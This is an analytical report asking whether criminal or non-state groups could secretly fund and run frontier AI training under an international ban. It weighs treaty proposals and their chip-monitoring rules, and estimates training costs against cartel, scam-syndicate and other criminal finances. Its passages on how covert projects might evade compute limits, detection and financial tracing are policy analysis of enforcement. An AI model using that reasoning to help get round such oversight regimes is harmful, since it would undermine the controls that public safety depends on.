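# Could criminal and other non-state groups fund and run frontier-scale AI training under a ban?

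## The argument that a ban would hand AI to criminals

Proposals to ban or pause the development of advanced AI rest on the worry that companies will soon build systems they cannot control. Some would have a single country stop on its own. Others call for a treaty led by the United States and China, with inspectors and limits on computer chips. A common objection is that law-abiding companies would stop, but drug cartels, terrorist groups and firms willing to break the law would take over the work, so the same dangerous technology would still be built, by worse actors.

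Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a careful version of the argument in a 2023 essay. She predicted that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser rules. Much of her forecast depends on her assumption that the pause would not be global. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would avoid detection by remotely using computers rented in countries that had not joined, and they would presumably care less about safety than the legal labs. The least cautious researchers would work for foreign labs, some of them remotely. She also expected enforcement to get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

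The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same worry in a 2026 paper on the best time to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. His long list of ways a pause could do harm includes the possibility that work might go underground, or shift to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. He puts no probability on this. He also says that weak enforcement leaves development to the states that refuse to join and to the secret programmes of states that cheat, while enforcement tight enough to stop them might lead to something totalitarian.

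The argument can be made by analogy with drug prohibition, which the essayist Scott Alexander discusses in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He grants that banning cocaine gave rise to Mexican cartels and Colombian paramilitaries. But he thinks rules on AI chips would look more like the American rules on Xanax and Adderall, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and the main drawback is a great deal of aggravation for doctors and patients. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, since criminals sell a lot of counterfeit Xanax. However, criminals can't make advanced chips in a garage, as they can with pills.

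The campaign group PauseAI, which wants an international treaty, answers this objection in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It concedes that a rogue actor, most likely a state, might develop AI in secret. But it argues that tracking sales of GPUs (graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work) would expose some of these projects, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control enough of the supply chain to keep the chips from uncooperative states. It adds that a ban would remove the business incentive. PauseAI thinks non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, are unlikely to gather enough resources in secret to train an AGI, an AI about as capable as people in general, for at least a decade after large technology companies could do it.

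PauseAI offers no calculation for the decade, and this report considers later whether the figure holds as training costs fall. PauseAI is claiming a delay, which leaves open the possibility that the objection could eventually come true. The decade also starts on a date that nobody would observe under a successful ban, because the companies would have stopped before reaching that point.

### What has to be true

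Written out in full, the objection has six premises:

1. A ban stops the companies and laboratories that obey the law.
2. Somebody still wants more capable AI enough to pay for its development.
3. At least one non-state group can get the money, chips, electricity and people.
4. That group prefers to spend them on training a model.
5. It stays hidden until it has finished.
6. The result is worse than the result of having no ban.

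The safest of these claims is that companies would mostly obey, though Belrose expects some to exploit loopholes in the definition of a forbidden model. The comparison with drugs is less apt for demand, because a cocaine user under prohibition has no legal substitute, while businesses and private individuals under most proposed AI bans could keep using existing models. An illegal developer could therefore charge only for whatever its model did better, and could not advertise it. In this sense, PauseAI is right about the business incentive. But that point does not cover groups that would use a model themselves, for profit or for violence, or groups that want to build one for reasons unrelated to money.

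For the argument to hold, the same group must have the means, the motive and the ability to keep the project secret. A cartel with cash and a ransomware gang with programmers would have to work together to train a model, and either could inform on the other. A bigger project would also finish sooner but be easier to detect. However, there are many such groups, and the argument needs only one of them to succeed.

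They differ a good deal in what they would bring:

- Drug cartels have cash and long practice in smuggling and bribery, but no obvious use for a research laboratory.
- Fraud and ransomware syndicates live by computers already and know how to move money across borders.
- Armed and terrorist groups have political or religious aims, and some of them hold territory.
- Sects can combine wealth with educated and obedient members; Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the case that people usually cite.
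- Rogue firms begin as legitimate companies and carry on after the ban with staff and equipment that they acquired lawfully.

A government might also protect any of them, which would make it hard to distinguish the non-state group from the state.

The comparison with a world that has no ban gets the least attention, and it accounts for much of the disagreement. People who trust the leading companies to build advanced AI safely will see a criminal developer as purely a loss, while those who expect any developer to lose control of a superintelligence, whatever its intentions, will care much more about when it is built. If the companies would have built it in 2030 and a cartel builds it in 2045, the ban has delayed it by fifteen years. Criminals would also have AI without a ban, because they could use whatever the companies sold, published or failed to secure.

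### Training, running and counting

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds in text and other data, and a program measures how far each of the model's predictions was from the right answer, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This process repeats across trillions of words. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and a single use takes almost no computing power compared with training.

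The distinction between training a model and running it matters for any ban because training happens once and produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware to load them can run the model without the developer's permission. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it somewhat further on a narrower set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost.

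Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. People write these totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 FLOP is a million billion billion operations. Training requires chips that Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes as specialised hardware, designed for the heavy computation of training and running advanced models. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022.

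An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training. No run achieves that in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose that a run gets 40% of the top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. Then:

one H100 for one year ≈ 0.4 × 10^15 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

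A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 80 years. A thousand H100s would finish it in a month, and sixteen would need five years. Developers can cut these times by up to about half if they accept less precise arithmetic.

### Two proposed regimes

What a criminal group would have to evade depends on the ban. Two detailed proposals differ enough to be worth having side by side.

The stricter one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits all new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller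 ones would need neither. Such limits are called compute thresholds.

The upper limit is low enough that a group could break it with a training run smaller than anything a leading company would call frontier work. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. A run well below either figure could still exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and because better methods let a run of a given size produce a more capable model every year.

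Inspectors can enforce a threshold on training compute only if they know where the chips are. The draft therefore bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the arithmetic above, a cluster at the limit would pass the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need five years to reach the upper one. A determined cheat could make limited progress with such a cluster, but training a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would take about twenty years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest a lower limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the heading *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*. They admit that this would hamper some people with interesting projects, but think the limit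 is worth it.

Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, power consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers. They would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, because better methods would weaken a limit on computing power alone. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, few enough to keep in touch with. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and could then disrupt a project by other means. The two threats to the treaty that they name are countries outside it and secret state-backed projects inside it. The paper discusses criminal groups as possible misusers of AI but hardly mentions that they might build it.

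The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* presents it as a year-by-year scenario, intended more as a recommendation than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips register with the government and submit to inspection, and buyers need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models publish basic facts about their work, including the size of their training runs. Eventually the chips carry software that lets either government halt them.

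Plan A would let licensed companies keep training better models through the early 2030s. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. They would then hold it at about the level of the most brilliant people while researchers worked on safety. Companies could not release new open-weight models after 2030. The planners expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and they worry mainly that a rival government would use the rest.

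For an outside group trying to train AI in secret, the regimes differ most in how they treat research. The MIRI draft makes research on better methods illegal, so the group would have to make its own discoveries or recruit someone willing to break the law. Plan A requires companies to publish their methods, so that dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders and governments can more easily spot each other's cheating, but the covert group could read the publications too. It would still lack chips, but it would know how to use them if it got them.

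### Three different goals

The claim that "criminals would develop AI" can mean at least three things, and a fact that supports one often doesn't support the others.

The frontier could keep moving under a ban, either because some countries pause while others continue, as Belrose had in mind, or because the ceiling under Plan A is still rising. A criminal group that wanted to lead would then have to overtake organisations with far more chips, lawful suppliers and no need to hide. Under a partial ban, other companies that operate openly would also catch up with the leaders before it did. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Criminal groups would probably be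 behind in secret work too. A reader in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement observed that the American and Chinese governments could build covert projects with more computing power and knowledge than any outsider.

If a ban freezes the frontier, the cost of reaching it falls over time. PauseAI's figure of a decade applies to this case, as does the most serious form of the objection. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI will not always require enormous amounts of computing power. Even with new models banned, they write, people could study existing ones and find hints towards more efficient methods. Bostrom mentions the extreme case, in which a pause lasts until dangerous models run on consumer hardware and no one can govern them. The MIRI draft restricts research to slow the fall in cost, while Plan A counts on achieving the deal's aims before the cost falls too far. Alexander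 says in *Introducing Plan A* that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anybody could hide a few scattered supercomputers, and that this is one reason to achieve those aims within a few decades.

Often, though, a group would have no reason to train a model that only matches the frontier as it stood when the ban began. If such a model is open-weight, the group can download it instead of spending years on a copy. Illegal training makes sense only for a capability that nobody has released, or for one beyond the point where the ban stopped everyone else. Supporters of a ban are most alarmed by the prospect of a hidden project that goes past that frontier towards superintelligence, which would take more than copying existing models.

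Criminals could also use models that already exist, which requires no large training run. They may fine-tune these models, but a ban on large-scale training would barely affect that. Sixteen H100s are far too few for frontier training but enough to run a large open-weight model. Neither regime depends on deleting the copies already in circulation, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says explicitly that Plan A involves no hunt for them. Scher and colleagues recognize this gap and write that if someone has already trained a model that can do catastrophic harm just by being run, governments would also have to control inference, by more invasive means. They want the ban to come before anyone trains such a model.

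This use of AI by criminals does not depend on a ban. In 2026, a gang can run a fraud with a downloaded model while companies are free to train any model they like. The gang's success is not evidence that it could have trained the model itself.

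## What a frontier training project costs

Anyone who knows how large a training run will be can estimate its computing bill with two lines of arithmetic:

chip-hours = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The computation it yields is the chip's peak speed multiplied by its utilisation and by 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. They put the peak speed of an H100-class chip at 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP.

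If a chip rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone, takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs $1.4 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP, about half of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4, costs $14 million. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed the run that produced xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That comes to 351 million chip-hours and about $700 million.

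The formula's results are consistent with the little that companies have disclosed. Epoch AI estimated from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would cost about $50 million at the same rent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

Two dollars an hour was a fair price at the start of 2026 but is now too low. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April, not far below their level in early 2023, even though newer chips had come out since. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026)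 gives mid-October prices of $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. The largest known run would cost about $960 million at $2.74 and about $1.2 billion at $3.53.

Utilisation matters as much as price, and an inexperienced team should probably expect less than 40%. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training on the H800, a chip as fast as the H100 on paper but with slower memory and slower links to other chips. They assume even less for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. At 15% and $2.74 an hour, the bill for 5 × 10^26 FLOP rises to $2.6 billion. A team skilled enough to use less precise, 8-bit arithmetic throughout could halve the bill, because an H100's peak speed at that precision is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

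Grok 4 may no longer hold the record. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) has limited data on closed models after early 2025. The biggest data centre Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, built by Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, and used by Anthropic, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly five times the Grok 4 run. Renting that much computing power for 100 days would cost $4.6 billion. However, Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, and got a better model by putting more of the effort into the later stages of training. A group that only wanted a dangerous model might not need a record-breaking run.

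### Renting and buying

The prices so far assume that the developer can rent chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Under the partial ban that Belrose had in mind, an illegal developer could perhaps do the same in a country outside the ban. Under a global ban with registered data centres, chip owners would risk their business by renting to a covert group, so the group would have to buy its own chips.

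Renting chips at scale is hard even for legitimate customers. SemiAnalysis reports that suppliers rent out most chips on privately negotiated contracts of six months or more, often with part of the price paid up front. When it asked providers for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half had sold out completely. An unknown customer who wanted 100,000 chips for a few months would have had little chance of getting them at any advertised price.

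The New Carlisle site gives a rough purchase price. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $35 billion, which works out at $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, including the building, cooling and power equipment. Other figures fall on both sides of this:

- A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If it held chips in the same proportion to power as OpenAI's data centres did at the end of 2025, each H100-equivalent would cost about $42,000.
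- A server with eight H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have more memory, costs about $450,000 according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*. That is $56,000 a chip before anyone has paid for a building.

A small buyer would probably pay nearer the second price, and an illegal one more than that.

The cost depends heavily on how fast the group wants to finish. In 100 days, a run of 351 million chip-hours would need 146,000 chips, which would cost $7.3 billion at $50,000 a chip. Over two years, the same run would need only 20,000 chips and cost about $1 billion.

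| Size of run | Rent at $2 an hour | Rent at $2.74 an hour | Buy chips and finish in 100 days | Buy chips and finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | 290 chips, $15 million | 40 chips, $2 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $19 million | 2,900 chips, $146 million | 400 chips, $20 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $700 million | $960 million | 146,000 chips, $7.3 billion | 20,000 chips, $1 billion |

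The two-year purchase costs about as much as renting because $50,000 is also roughly the rent on an H100 for two years. Someone who buys chips for a 100-day run pays seven to eight times the rent but still has a cluster with years of use left. A company could rent out the spare time or sell the hardware. A covert group could train another model or run the one it had already trained, but it would need the full purchase price before it started.

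Published estimates of training costs usually leave this out. The best-known study, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), counted only electricity and the share of the chips' working life that each run used up. By that measure, the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, and the largest would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Estimates from rental prices were about twice as high. Counting only the used share of the chips' life suits a company like Google that keeps its chips busy for years, but it badly understates the cash that a group with one project and no other use for the chips would have to find.

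Running the cluster costs much less than building it. Epoch AI estimates that the one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate, including electricity, maintenance, staff and water. At the same ratio of operating to upfront cost, a billion-dollar cluster would cost about $24 million a year to run. Hiding its electricity use is a separate problem, covered later.

Companies rarely choose to train slowly, because a model that takes two years to train has to compete with models that rivals started later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI has used such trends to estimate the longest run worth starting. If a ban slowed progress everywhere, developers would have less reason to hurry, so an illegal developer might sensibly accept a schedule that no company would. Over two years, though, chips could fail and people could reveal the project. At the small end, the slow run of 10^24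 FLOP costs no more than a large house in an expensive city, but its 40 chips are still more than twice MIRI's limit for an unmonitored site.

### Paying for the mistakes

Before the run that produces a finished model, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only 9.6% went on the final runs of released models. They checked this pattern against the accounts that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published before joining the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's.

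So for every dollar of final training, these companies spent another $3.40 to $9.40 on computing for research. At the same ratios, a project built around a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $85 million to $200 million in rented computing, compared with $19 million for the final run alone, and one built around 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost $4.3 billion to $10 billion. A group building only one model could spend somewhat less, because these budgets paid for whole product lines. MiniMax's included a video generator that took about 40% of its spending on final runs.

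If the group owns its chips, the experiments make the project longer. The cluster of 146,000 chips would take more than 14 months at MiniMax's ratio and nearly three years at OpenAI's. The cheaper cluster of 20,000 chips would take about nine years at MiniMax's ratio and 21 at OpenAI's. The billion-dollar version therefore works only for people who already know what to run and get it right the first time.

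Even OpenAI doesn't always manage that. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that many users found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI itself thought it was worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI could absorb the loss and try a different approach, but a group that had put all its resources into one run would be left with only a poor model and used chips.

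### How much a follower can save

Developers spend much of their research money finding out what works, and the second developer to train a given kind of model may not have to repeat that spending. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor could reproduce the leaders' results for a fraction of the original cost by learning from them. The competitor can read the leaders' papers, hear rumours, study how their models behave, or train its own model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Knowing that something is possible also saves effort.

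This argument seems right to me in outline, but the accounts of three companies can't say how large the saving is.

 

If followers skip experiments, final runs should make up a larger share of their computing bill. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and without the video models MiniMax's falls to a similar level, about 12%, though that figure is a lower bound. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The share is also a poor test because a follower may save on the final run as well as on the experiments. The totals are more suggestive, since both Chinese companies developed and released a series of models on less than a twentieth of OpenAI's research computing budget, although they also spent far less on final training.

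Under a ban, the saving would depend on the group's goal. A group that wanted to copy the frontier as it stood when the ban began could learn from everything published before then and, under Plan A, from later publications too. A group that wanted to go past everyone else would have nobody to follow and would have to pay for its own failed experiments.

### Staff and data

Staff are the next largest expense. Cottier and colleagues examined a few models in detail, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs, counting company shares as pay. Hardware accounted for 47% to 67%, and electricity for only 2% to 6%. The staff share is lower in newer accounts from two Chinese companies. Epoch AI lists $48 million for staff and $142 million for research computing at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, and $72 million for staff and $183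 million for research computing at Z.ai in the first half of that year. Staff at these companies cost between a third and two-fifths as much as research computing, and some of them must have worked on sales and other tasks that a covert group wouldn't need. But a covert group might have to pay its researchers much more to make up for the risk of prison.

Data is harder to price. Its value is mostly in reducing the compute a developer has to buy. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Moving from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed for a given result 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for methods. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's upper limit, so the numbers may not hold for large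 models. An illegal developer could use these public collections too, but would find it harder to get the material that leading companies commission from experts or generate with their unreleased models.

Leaving aside any special purchases of data, and adding staff in the Chinese proportions, a whole project with rented chips would cost very roughly:

- $11 million to $28 million for a final run of 10^24 FLOP
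- $110 million to $280 million for one of 10^25 FLOP
- $6 billion to $14 billion for one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP

These ranges assume that the ratio of experiments to final training is the same at every size, which nobody has shown. A skilled follower could spend much less, and a group that had to buy its chips and wanted quick results could spend much more.

### What the laboratories spend

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, about nine days of spending would cover the price of renting the compute for the largest known training run. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for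 xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2.

A covert developer wouldn't have to match all of this spending, because much of it pays for inference, which is running models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about equally between research and inference. If that split held in 2026, OpenAI would spend around $25 billion on research computing that year. A criminal group trying to keep up with an advancing frontier would need a budget of roughly that size, and it would have to increase it every year. If a ban had stopped the frontier from advancing, the group would have to pay to catch up only once, and it could spread the work over as many years as it was willing to risk detection.

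The companies rely on outside money to pay for all this. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories are planning infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond their profits and possibly beyond what they can raise by themselves. Investors cover part of the gap, and cloud companies cover more of it by building the data centres. According to SemiAnalysis, the cloud companies borrow the money against rental contracts of four or five years. A bank will lend against Anthropic's promise to pay rent until 2031, but a cartel or a sect would have to supply the money itself.

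## How much money criminal and armed groups could spend

A criminal group would have no bank or investor to fund a training run, so it would have to pay from savings or from what it could spare out of a year's income. Estimates of that income are unreliable because criminals don't publish accounts. Researchers infer it from drug seizures, surveys of drug users, victims' complaints and cryptocurrency records, and changing one assumption can move the result by billions of dollars. Officials and reporters also tend to repeat sales figures as though they were profits.

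### What the groups earn

Between 2015 and 2018, Mexican groups earned $4.5 billion a year from cocaine, $4.8 billion from heroin and $2.8 billion from methamphetamine, for a total of $12.1 billion, according to UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) figures reported in Vallarta Daily's *Mexico’s drug cartels generate over $12 billion annually*. These data are old, and fentanyl has since replaced much of the heroin, the largest source. The total also excludes income from extortion, stolen fuel and migrant smuggling.

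American estimates are higher. An article on the website CAINZ attributes to the Department of Homeland Security an estimate of $19 billion to $29 billion a year from sales of all drugs in the United States. I have that figure only second-hand, and official estimates of this kind have been unreliable before. In 2006 the White House drug office put Mexican traffickers' revenue from American sales at more than $13.8 billion, 61% of it from marijuana, but it later distanced itself from the figure. Grech (2007), in *Mexican cartels are a big U.S. business*, reported that the Government Accountability Office had estimated $23 billion. Any figure from $12 billion to $29 billion a year is defensible today.

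Scam syndicates in Southeast Asia probably make more. They run compounds, especially in Cambodia and Myanmar, where workers, some of them trafficked, talk strangers into fake romances and investments. In April 2025 the UNODC estimated that hundreds of these centres made just under $40 billion a year in profit (Euronews, 2025). Its next report, in July 2026, estimated losses rather than profit, and found that scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 (Internazionale, *Crime gangs snare more than $88 billion in scams in Asia-Pacific*, 2026).

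Subtracting one UNODC figure from the other does not give the syndicates' costs, because the $40 billion is what the centres make from victims worldwide, while the larger figure is what victims in one region lose. The two figures are also hard to reconcile. Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the region's losses had at least tripled since 2023, which would put the 2023 losses at no more than about $38 billion. That is slightly less than the profit the UNODC estimated for the centres not long afterwards. Either much of the profit came from victims elsewhere, or "profit" meant something closer to revenue.

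Estimates for ransomware gangs and Islamic State are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Ransomware gangs, which lock up victims' files and demand payment, have together probably collected about a billion dollars a year recently. Much of that goes to the freelance hackers who carry out the attacks. Islamic State taxed several million people and sold oil when it held large parts of Iraq and Syria. At its peak, around 2014 and 2015, it may have taken in one or two billion dollars a year. It has since lost that territory and most of that income, and its reserves are now probably in the tens of millions.

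### From income to money that can be invested

A cartel has to buy its supplies and pay its people before it can invest in anything. CAINZ estimates that Mexico's cartels had 160,000 to 185,000 members in 2022. Divided among that many people, $12.1 billion is $65,000 to $76,000 each, and the groups must also pay for drugs, weapons, vehicles and bribes out of that money.

No one controls all of the $12.1 billion, either. The cartels are rivals, and each is a loose alliance of local bosses and cells that keep much of what they earn. A leader who wanted to fund a research project would have to use his own share or persuade the others to contribute to something that would earn them nothing for years.

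Criminal groups must then convert their street proceeds into a form of payment that a chip supplier would accept. Fortune (2026) reported that American prosecutors see this step as a weak point and go after the brokers who move the money. Cartel leaders are vulnerable too, as Mexico handed the United States more than 90 high-level defendants with cartel ties in about a year. A leader who might be in an American prison before a training run ended would have good reason to spend his money sooner.

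Still, criminal groups can clearly move large sums. Huione Guarantee, an online marketplace in Cambodia where criminals buy fraud tools and laundering services, handled more than $24 billion in transactions over four years, according to *UN: Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP. That figure is turnover, so it can count the same dollar several times, and the marketplace keeps only its fees. But it suggests that a large syndicate could launder enough for a training project over a few years. Cartels may have access to some of the same services. *Cambodia’s scam-center underworld linked to Mexico’s Sinaloa Cartel and its cryptocurrency millions* (Cheang 2026) describes a connection between the two groups, though its headline refers only to millions of dollars, and a large training project would need billions.

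There is no published figure for how much a cartel could invest, so the best available method is to guess at each step of a calculation. Suppose the largest cartel earns a quarter of the UNODC's $12.1 billion, or about $3 billion. If two-thirds of that goes on supplies, wages, weapons and bribes, $1 billion is left. If launderers then take 10%, $900 million remains. If the leaders and their families spend half of that on themselves, the cartel has about $450 million a year to invest.

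A smaller cartel, with a tenth of the total income and only 20% left after costs, would have about $110 million. If we instead use the highest American figure, $29 billion, and keep the first set of guesses, the largest cartel would have $1.1 billion. These sums do not account for seizures.

Spending by scam centres is easier to estimate, because the UNODC's figure is already supposed to be profit. If "hundreds" of centres means between 200 and 900, the average centre makes $44 million to $200 million a year. Owners who reinvested half would have $22 million to $100 million a year to spend from each centre. Many of these groups reached an industrial scale by reinvesting their profits, according to UNODC text quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. After a crackdown, the operations reappear in other purpose-built business parks. So some criminals are used to investing heavily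 in buildings and equipment, at least when this expands a trade that already makes money.

### The Prince Group's bitcoin

Annual income figures leave out the wealth a successful network can build up over a decade. In October 2025 the United States announced that it had custody of about 127,271 bitcoin, worth roughly $15 billion, which it linked to Chen Zhi, the founder and chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Three months earlier, the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) had written about a record cryptocurrency seizure of $225 million by the US Secret Service. Even $225 million would have paid for a project built around a 10^25 FLOP training run, at the middle of the cost range for rented chips.

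In the US Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*, prosecutors allege that the Prince Group secretly ran scam compounds across Cambodia. The group had dozens of businesses in more than 30 countries and presented itself as a property, finance and consumer services company. Prosecutors say it trafficked hundreds of workers and forced them to defraud people online, paid officials for protection, and laundered the proceeds partly through its own gambling and cryptocurrency mining companies. They say stolen money funded the mining, and that Chen, the group's chairman, boasted that "the profit is considerable because there is no cost". When the indictment came out, no court had tested these allegations and Chen was still at large.

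If the allegations are right, one non-state network had more money than the largest known training run would cost. The whole project, including rented chips, experiments and staff, would cost $6 billion to $14 billion by the earlier estimates. The network also had property, front companies in many countries and some experience running large numbers of computers. This case is the best evidence that cost alone would not stop every criminal group.

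The $15 billion figure depends on a high bitcoin price, though. It values each coin at about $118,000, and bitcoin traded at less than half that for most of the years since Chen founded the group in 2015. Part of the fortune may therefore have come from a lucky investment that few other gangs could repeat. Selling so many coins quickly would also have pushed the price down and drawn attention. The $15 billion would have paid for one very large training run, but it would have covered only about four and a half months of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at the late-2026 rate, far too little to keep up as the frontier advanced.

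A covert AI project with a single rich backer could lose its budget and its suppliers in the same week, perhaps halfway through a training run. Chen kept the coins in private wallets outside any exchange and personally held the keys. This protects a fortune from partners and banks, but anyone who gets the keys can take everything at once. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement how the government had obtained the coins. On the same day, the US Treasury and the British government sanctioned Chen and companies and people linked to the group, which made it dangerous for legitimate suppliers to deal with them.

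Spending the money earlier would have avoided that loss but made the money easier to trace. Bitcoin transactions are public, so investigators can follow coins from wallet to wallet even if they don't know who owns them. Coins that stay in one wallet give investigators little to follow, but buying thousands of chips, a building and a power supply means making many payments to many suppliers.

### Who could pay for which run

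The table compares these sums with the cost of whole projects that use rented chips. Two of its rows are illustrations more than estimates. The ransomware row assumes a gang that collects $100 million in a very good year and keeps a quarter of it. The row for Islamic State at its peak assumes that the group could have spent a tenth of its income on such a project instead of on governing and fighting.

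| Source of money | Sum available | 10^24 FLOP ($11–28 million) | 10^25 FLOP ($110–280 million) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP ($6–14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State now, all reserves | Tens of millions of dollars at most | Perhaps | No | No |
| Successful ransomware gang, one year | About $25 million | Probably | No | No |
| Average scam centre, one year | $22–100 million | Probably | No | No |
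| Islamic State at its peak, one year | $100–200 million | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Syndicate with ten average scam centres, one year | $220 million–$1 billion | Yes | Probably | No |
| Large Mexican cartel, one year | $110 million–$1.1 billion | Yes | Probably | No |
| All Mexican cartels together, one year | $1.8–4.4 billion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prince Group bitcoin at its October 2025 price | $15 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, on paper |

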